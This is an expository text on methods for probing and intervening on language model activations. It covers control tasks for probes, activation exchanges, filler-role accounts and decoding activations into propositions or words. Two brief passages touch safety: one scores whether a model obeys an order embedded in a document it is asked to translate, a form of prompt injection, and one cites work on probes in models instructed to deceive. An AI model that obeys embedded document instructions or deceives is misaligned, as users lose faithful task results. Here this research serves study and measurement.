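A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

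In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different kind of probe also did well on random labels, with 74.5% accuracy. The paper questions whether such a score reflects only the probe, since the activations may make each word easy to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which also accounts for how much effort the probe needs.

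Labels for whole sentences need a different control. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, consider random word labels unsuitable for such tasks and compare their sentence probe with one trained on the output of an untrained network. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead adapts random labels so that all activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning share one label. A second control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position.

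A test of "Does Dora have the answer?" could do the same with verbs. The first control would give all sentences with "forget" one random label, to measure how well the probe can memorise verbs. The second would shuffle the real labels among the sentences with "forget", some of which are negated. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using something besides the verb.

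A probe for clause type can be highly selective just by detecting question marks, since it would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Control tasks guard against memorisation, but they don't rule out cues that correlate with the correct label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the probed property, but that inference is too strong for clause type.

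Testing on constructions that the probe has not met guards against such cues. The tester trains a separate probe on each construction, tests it on all the others and puts the results in a table. The pattern of successes suggests what each probe detects. (A dash means that the training sentences could not have taught the probe this cue.)

| What the probe detects | Trained on "Did Ann leave?", tested on "whether" clauses | Trained on "whether" clauses, tested on "if" questions | Trained on "whether" clauses, tested on "who" questions |
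|---|---|---|---|
| That a clause raises a question | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| A question mark or "did" | fails | – | – |
| The word "whether" | – | fails | fails |
| That the reader should reply | fails | – | – |

The last row does not necessarily show a fault in the model. A probe trained on questions addressed to the reader may have learned to detect force, and "Dora wonders whether Ann left" is not a question to the reader.

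The tester also needs to try the probe on verbs it was not trained on. If it was trained on "know", "remember" and "wonder", the tester can try "discover" and "be curious", and then verbs invented in the prompt. A probe can memorise random labels for its training verbs, but those labels don't help with a new verb, so a probe that succeeds on new verbs has not simply memorised the old ones.

### Two precedents from grammar

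Two studies from 2026 applied controls like these to grammaticality. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They counted it as successful only if it significantly outperformed probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

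Li and Kim trained a probe on each of 40 sets of sentences from BLiMP and tested each probe on all 40 sets, giving 1,600 results per model. At the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% for the smallest model to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out tests on the same grammatical phenomenon barely changed the success rate, though accuracy was about 7 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena. They also tested the probes just before the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, where there should be no signal, and found none beyond noise. The equivalent check here is to read the activations at "knows" in "Dora knows that Ann left" and "Dora knows whether Ann left". The two sentences are still identical at that point, so any success would mean the experiment has an error.

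Grammatical sentences are also usually more probable and more plausible than ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim dealt with this in three ways:

- *Probability.* They trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes had been detecting probability, this would have ruined them, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.
- *Plausibility.* They tested the probes on sentences that were all implausible. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on average.
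- *Other properties.* They took directions for truth, plausibility and similar properties, and removed from the grammaticality direction whatever it shared with them. The probes still worked. When they removed what it shared with other grammaticality directions, the probes failed, which confirms that the method can remove a signal.

Even in the five models where the signal was strongest, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy on English, compared with 50% for guessing.

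Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained their probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and on copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The probe also worked on benchmarks written by linguists and, to some extent, in six other languages. It was better than the model's sentence probabilities at detecting grammatical errors, but worse at detecting implausible events. Its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47), although a different probe could recover much of the variation in probability from the same activations. A model's activations therefore contain information about many properties at once, and which one a probe detects depends on how the researcher sets up the training data.

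For questions, the equivalent of the probability test is to train on sentences where a suspected cue is misleading. For example, "Ann left?" has a question mark but declarative word order, while "Dora asked whether Ann left." has an interrogative clause but no question mark. Grammaticality can also be one of the directions to remove.

### Exchanging activations

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, a researcher can run the model on two sentences and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) did this with questions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. The sentence "I wonder who the man liked" can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I wonder if the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". They looked for a direction that carries this difference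 in the activations of Pythia, a family of small open models.

If **b** is the list of activations for the sentence being changed, **s** is the list for the other sentence and **a** is the direction (with length 1), the new activations are

**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**)**a**.

Suppose the first sentence has a value of −3 along **a** and the second has a value of +2. The formula adds 5**a** to the first sentence, which raises its value to +2 and leaves its other properties the same. The researchers adjusted only **a**, not the model, until this change made the model predict the ending that suits the other sentence.

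A direction found in this way might work only for the sentences used to find it, so Boguraev and colleagues tested each one on other constructions. The seven constructions included questions under "know", questions under "wonder" and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked". Directions found with some constructions also worked on others, significantly better than on two control tasks. Transfer was weaker between "who" and "what", and between one-clause and two-clause sentences.

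Their experiment does not concern what "know" and "wonder" mean. "I know who the man liked" and "I wonder who the man liked" can both end at the same point, so the model can predict the ending without distinguishing the verbs. But the method can be adapted to verb meaning:

1. Check that the model correctly answers follow-up questions about "Dora knows whether Ann left" and "Dora wonders whether Ann left".
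2. Using many pairs that differ only in the verb, learn a direction **a** that changes the answers from those for "knows" to those for "wonders". Do this separately for each layer and word position.
3. Run a new sentence with "wonders", such as "Emil wonders whether Cem stayed", and save its activations.
4. Run "Dora knows whether Ann left" and apply the formula, with **s** taken from the sentence about Emil.
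5. Ask the follow-up questions and compare the answers with those from step 1.
6. Repeat the exchange in the other direction, and with a random direction in place of **a**.

The second sentence uses different people and events to help isolate the verb's contribution. If the exchange carries over only that contribution, the model should respond as if it had read "Dora wonders whether Ann left". The table shows how each answer should change under this explanation and under three others.

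| Follow-up question | Verb's contribution | "Whether" read as "that" | A push towards "no" | Whole sentence copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Dora have the answer? | yes → no | yes → no | yes → no | yes → cannot tell |
| Is Dora still undecided? | no → yes | no → yes | no → no | no → cannot tell |
| Who is the sentence about? | Dora → Dora | Dora → Dora | Dora → Dora | Dora → Emil |
| Did Ann leave? | cannot tell → cannot tell | yes → cannot tell | cannot tell → no | cannot tell → cannot tell |

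Asking whether Dora has the answer is the most obvious follow-up, but it does not distinguish between the first three explanations. The check in step 1 should already exclude a model that reads "whether" as "that".

An exchange at the verb in the earliest layers amounts to replacing one word with another, so it would show little beyond how the model responds to "wonders". An exchange at the end of the sentence in a later layer tests whether the verb's contribution has reached a point where the model could have combined it with the clause.

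With commands, the tester can swap the activations for "told" and "promised". In "Ann told Ben to write LANTERN", the person who has to write should change from Ben to Ann, while the speaker should remain Ann. Another swap would replace the activations that mark this sentence as a report with those that mark "Write LANTERN" as an order. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a suitable way to score the results. It places questions inside documents and checks how the model handles them. If the task is translation, for example, the model can translate the question, leave it out or answer it. Suppose the user asks for a translation of a note that contains the sentence about Ann and Ben. If the swap changes the sentence's force from report to order, the model should write LANTERN instead of translating the sentence. If the model leaves the sentence out, the swap has probably damaged the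 activations.

### Fillers and roles

Exchanging a verb's contribution presupposes that the model stores it separately from everything else. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer an account of how a model might do this. A sentence consists of fillers, such as "Ann" and "Ben", that occupy roles, such as subject and object. Without roles, "Ann told Ben" and "Ben told Ann" would have the same representation. The account represents each filler and each role as a list of numbers and binds them by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, written *f* ⊗ *r*. The activations *h* are then approximately

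*h* = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *c*,

where *W* is a table of weights and *c* is a constant. A linear probe for the subject would work by reversing the binding for that one role. An exchange that replaces one subject with another would change the filler and leave the role alone.

Zhang and McCoy tested the account on sentences like "The actor will see the chef". For three large language models, it explained over 60% of the variation in the activations at the full stop. They also used the formula to calculate the effect of replacing one subject with another. The calculated changes altered the models' output almost exactly as actually replacing the subject did, with correlations above 0.999. Only a few positions in a sentence affect the output much, so agreement at the others probably helped raise the correlations.

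All these sentences had the same simple structure, without embedded clauses, but the account makes a prediction about them. If "knows" and "wonders" are fillers of the main-verb role, replacing one with the other should always change the activations by

*W*((*f*_wonders − *f*_knows) ⊗ *r*_verb),

whoever the subject is and whatever the question is about. A tester could measure this change in "Dora knows whether Ann left", add it to the activations for "Emil knows whether Cem stayed" and see whether the model then treats Emil as undecided.

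Success would fit the account, but it would be weak evidence of composition. A model could keep an orderly list of which word fills which role without ever working out what the words mean together. "Told" and "promised" allow a more informative test, because they assign the obligation differently. Let *d*₁ be the change in activations from "Ann told Ben to close the window" to "Ann promised Ben to close the window", and *d*₂ the same change with the names swapped. If the model has only grammatical roles, each change replaces one verb with another, so *d*₁ = *d*₂. If it also has a role for the person who is bound, *d*₁ moves that role from Ben to Ann and *d*₂ moves it from Ann to Ben. The verbs cancel when one change is subtracted from the other, which leaves

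*d*₁ − *d*₂ = 2*W*((*f*_Ann − *f*_Ben) ⊗ *r*_bound).

If the difference has this form and the same direction *r*_bound for other names and other verbs like "promise", that would be evidence that the model has computed who is bound. The difference could be part of the variation that Zhang and McCoy's three roles don't explain.

Nested commands would test the account further. In "Ann told Ben to tell Cem to close the window", one role must contain a structure with its own roles. Zhang and McCoy did not include roles within roles.

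An older method is to predict the activations for a phrase from those for its two parts. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, found that a weighted sum plus a constant did this fairly well in models such as BERT and GPT-2. But the phrases it predicted best were generally not the ones people judged compositional rather than idiomatic. So predicting the activations for "knows whether Ann left" from those for "knows" and "whether Ann left" would not be enough to show that a model composes the meaning.

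### When a probe or an exchange fails

When a probe for the verb's effect on the question performs no better than chance, the tester should first check the model's behaviour. If the model answers questions about Dora correctly, the information must be available somewhere in the model, and the tester has probed the wrong place or used the wrong method.

The end of the sentence may be the wrong place to probe. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gave models descriptions of objects moving between boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the final token could not recover the contents of all the boxes. A model might similarly combine "Dora", "knows" and "whether Ann left" only when asked about them. The tester should then try the probe at the end of a follow-up question. For each label, "yes" should be the right answer in half of the cases, so that the probe cannot succeed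 by detecting the upcoming answer.

The information may also be in a form that a linear probe cannot use. To check for this, the tester can train a small neural network as a probe and give it the same control tasks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), however, networks recovered nothing extra in the cases where linear probes had done poorly. It is more likely that the model never computed the meaning if its behaviour is also wrong and the same type of probe can find something simpler, such as the subject's name, in the same activations. This evidence is still not conclusive, because no one can try every possible probe.

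Unbalanced labels can hide a failure. The study of boxes used 100 probes, one per object, and in one of its examples only two objects were present. Probes that always predicted "not present" would be 98% accurate on that example. The label "not in force" could cause the same problem with commands if most commands in the data have no condition.

When an exchange fails although the probe succeeded, the model may not use the information that the probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) is about this possibility in models instructed to deceive. The model may instead attend to "knows" when it processes the follow-up question, since the exchange at the end of the sentence left that word unchanged. Several directions may also carry the same information, so that changing one has little effect. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* does not accept removing a single direction as a test of whether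 the model needs the information. The tester can repeat the exchange at every word from the verb onwards, and with several directions at once. Before concluding that the model does not use the information, they should also confirm that the same procedure can exchange something easy, such as Dora for Emil.

### Decoding propositions

The methods so far test for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Other methods try to recover what a model represents and express it as a list of propositions or a description in words. The output format limits what these methods can find.

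Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt developed probes that decode propositions. The philosopher David Chalmers describes their method in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One probe detects names and another detects countries. A third matches each name to its country, using a part of the activations where items that belong together have similar values. If the text says that Greg lives in Italy, the probes output LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers notes that the method is far from open-ended, because it cannot produce propositions the researcher did not anticipate.

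This format cannot express a question or a command. "Greg lives in Italy", "Does Greg live in Italy?" and "Greg's boss told him to live in Italy" all connect Greg with Italy, so the decoder might produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy) for all three. Running it on such sentences would be a simple and useful experiment. If it gave the same output each time, it would be a mistake to read that output as a list of the model's beliefs for the second and third sentences.

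The format could be extended in line with the theories of questions and commands:

| Sentence | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Dora wonders whether Greg lives in Italy. | Wonders(Dora, {LivesIn(Greg, Italy), not LivesIn(Greg, Italy)}) |
| Dora knows who lives in Italy. | Knows(Dora, LivesIn(?, Italy)) |
| Ann told Greg to live in Italy. | Ordered(Ann, Greg, obeyed if LivesIn(Greg, Italy)) |

The decoder would need another probe to detect which clause belongs to which verb, and it would have to allow nested structures. Even then, Knows(Dora, LivesIn(?, Italy)) would not specify an exhaustive reading, for the same reason that SLOG's formulas do not.

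An earlier method, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), has a different limitation. The researchers wrote out possible facts about a scene, such as what each beaker contains, and trained a classifier to pick the one that best matched the activations. The classifier could rely on only one candidate for each beaker being true. But with "Dora wonders whether the beaker is empty", neither "empty" nor "not empty" is the right choice. The candidates would have to be questions, and the classifier would pick the one Dora is wondering about.

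### Putting activations into words

Newer methods produce ordinary text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites several, including Patchscopes, LatentQA and natural language autoencoders. LatentQA trains a language model to decode activations into natural language. Natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in 2026, turn activations into a description in words and then reconstruct the activations from that description.

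English can express any question or command, but a correct English description of a model's activations doesn't show which model composed the meaning. If the activations contain only "Dora", "wonders", "Ann" and "left", a fluent language model could assemble them into "Dora is wondering whether Ann left". The description would then be correct because the model that wrote it can compose, even if the model under study can't. A model can also repeat a sentence without grasping its meaning, just as Lewis said that someone can translate a sentence into a notation without knowing what it means.

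A fairer test would be to ask about consequences that the wording does not state. From the activations for "Ann promised Ben to close the window", the describing model should be able to identify who will be at fault if the window stays open. As a control, it should get the same question with the activations of the separate words, taken from sentences where they do not form a promise. If it answers equally well in both cases, it is composing the meaning itself.

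Testers can also use exchanges to check the descriptions. After the exchange that makes "Dora knows whether Ann left" behave like a sentence with "wonders", the description should change from Dora having the answer to Dora being undecided. With an autoencoder, testers can also edit the description so that Dora is undecided, reconstruct the activations from the edited text and put them back into the original model. If the model then answers that Dora has not made up her mind, but still gives the same answers about who she is and what the question concerns, the description has captured something the model uses.
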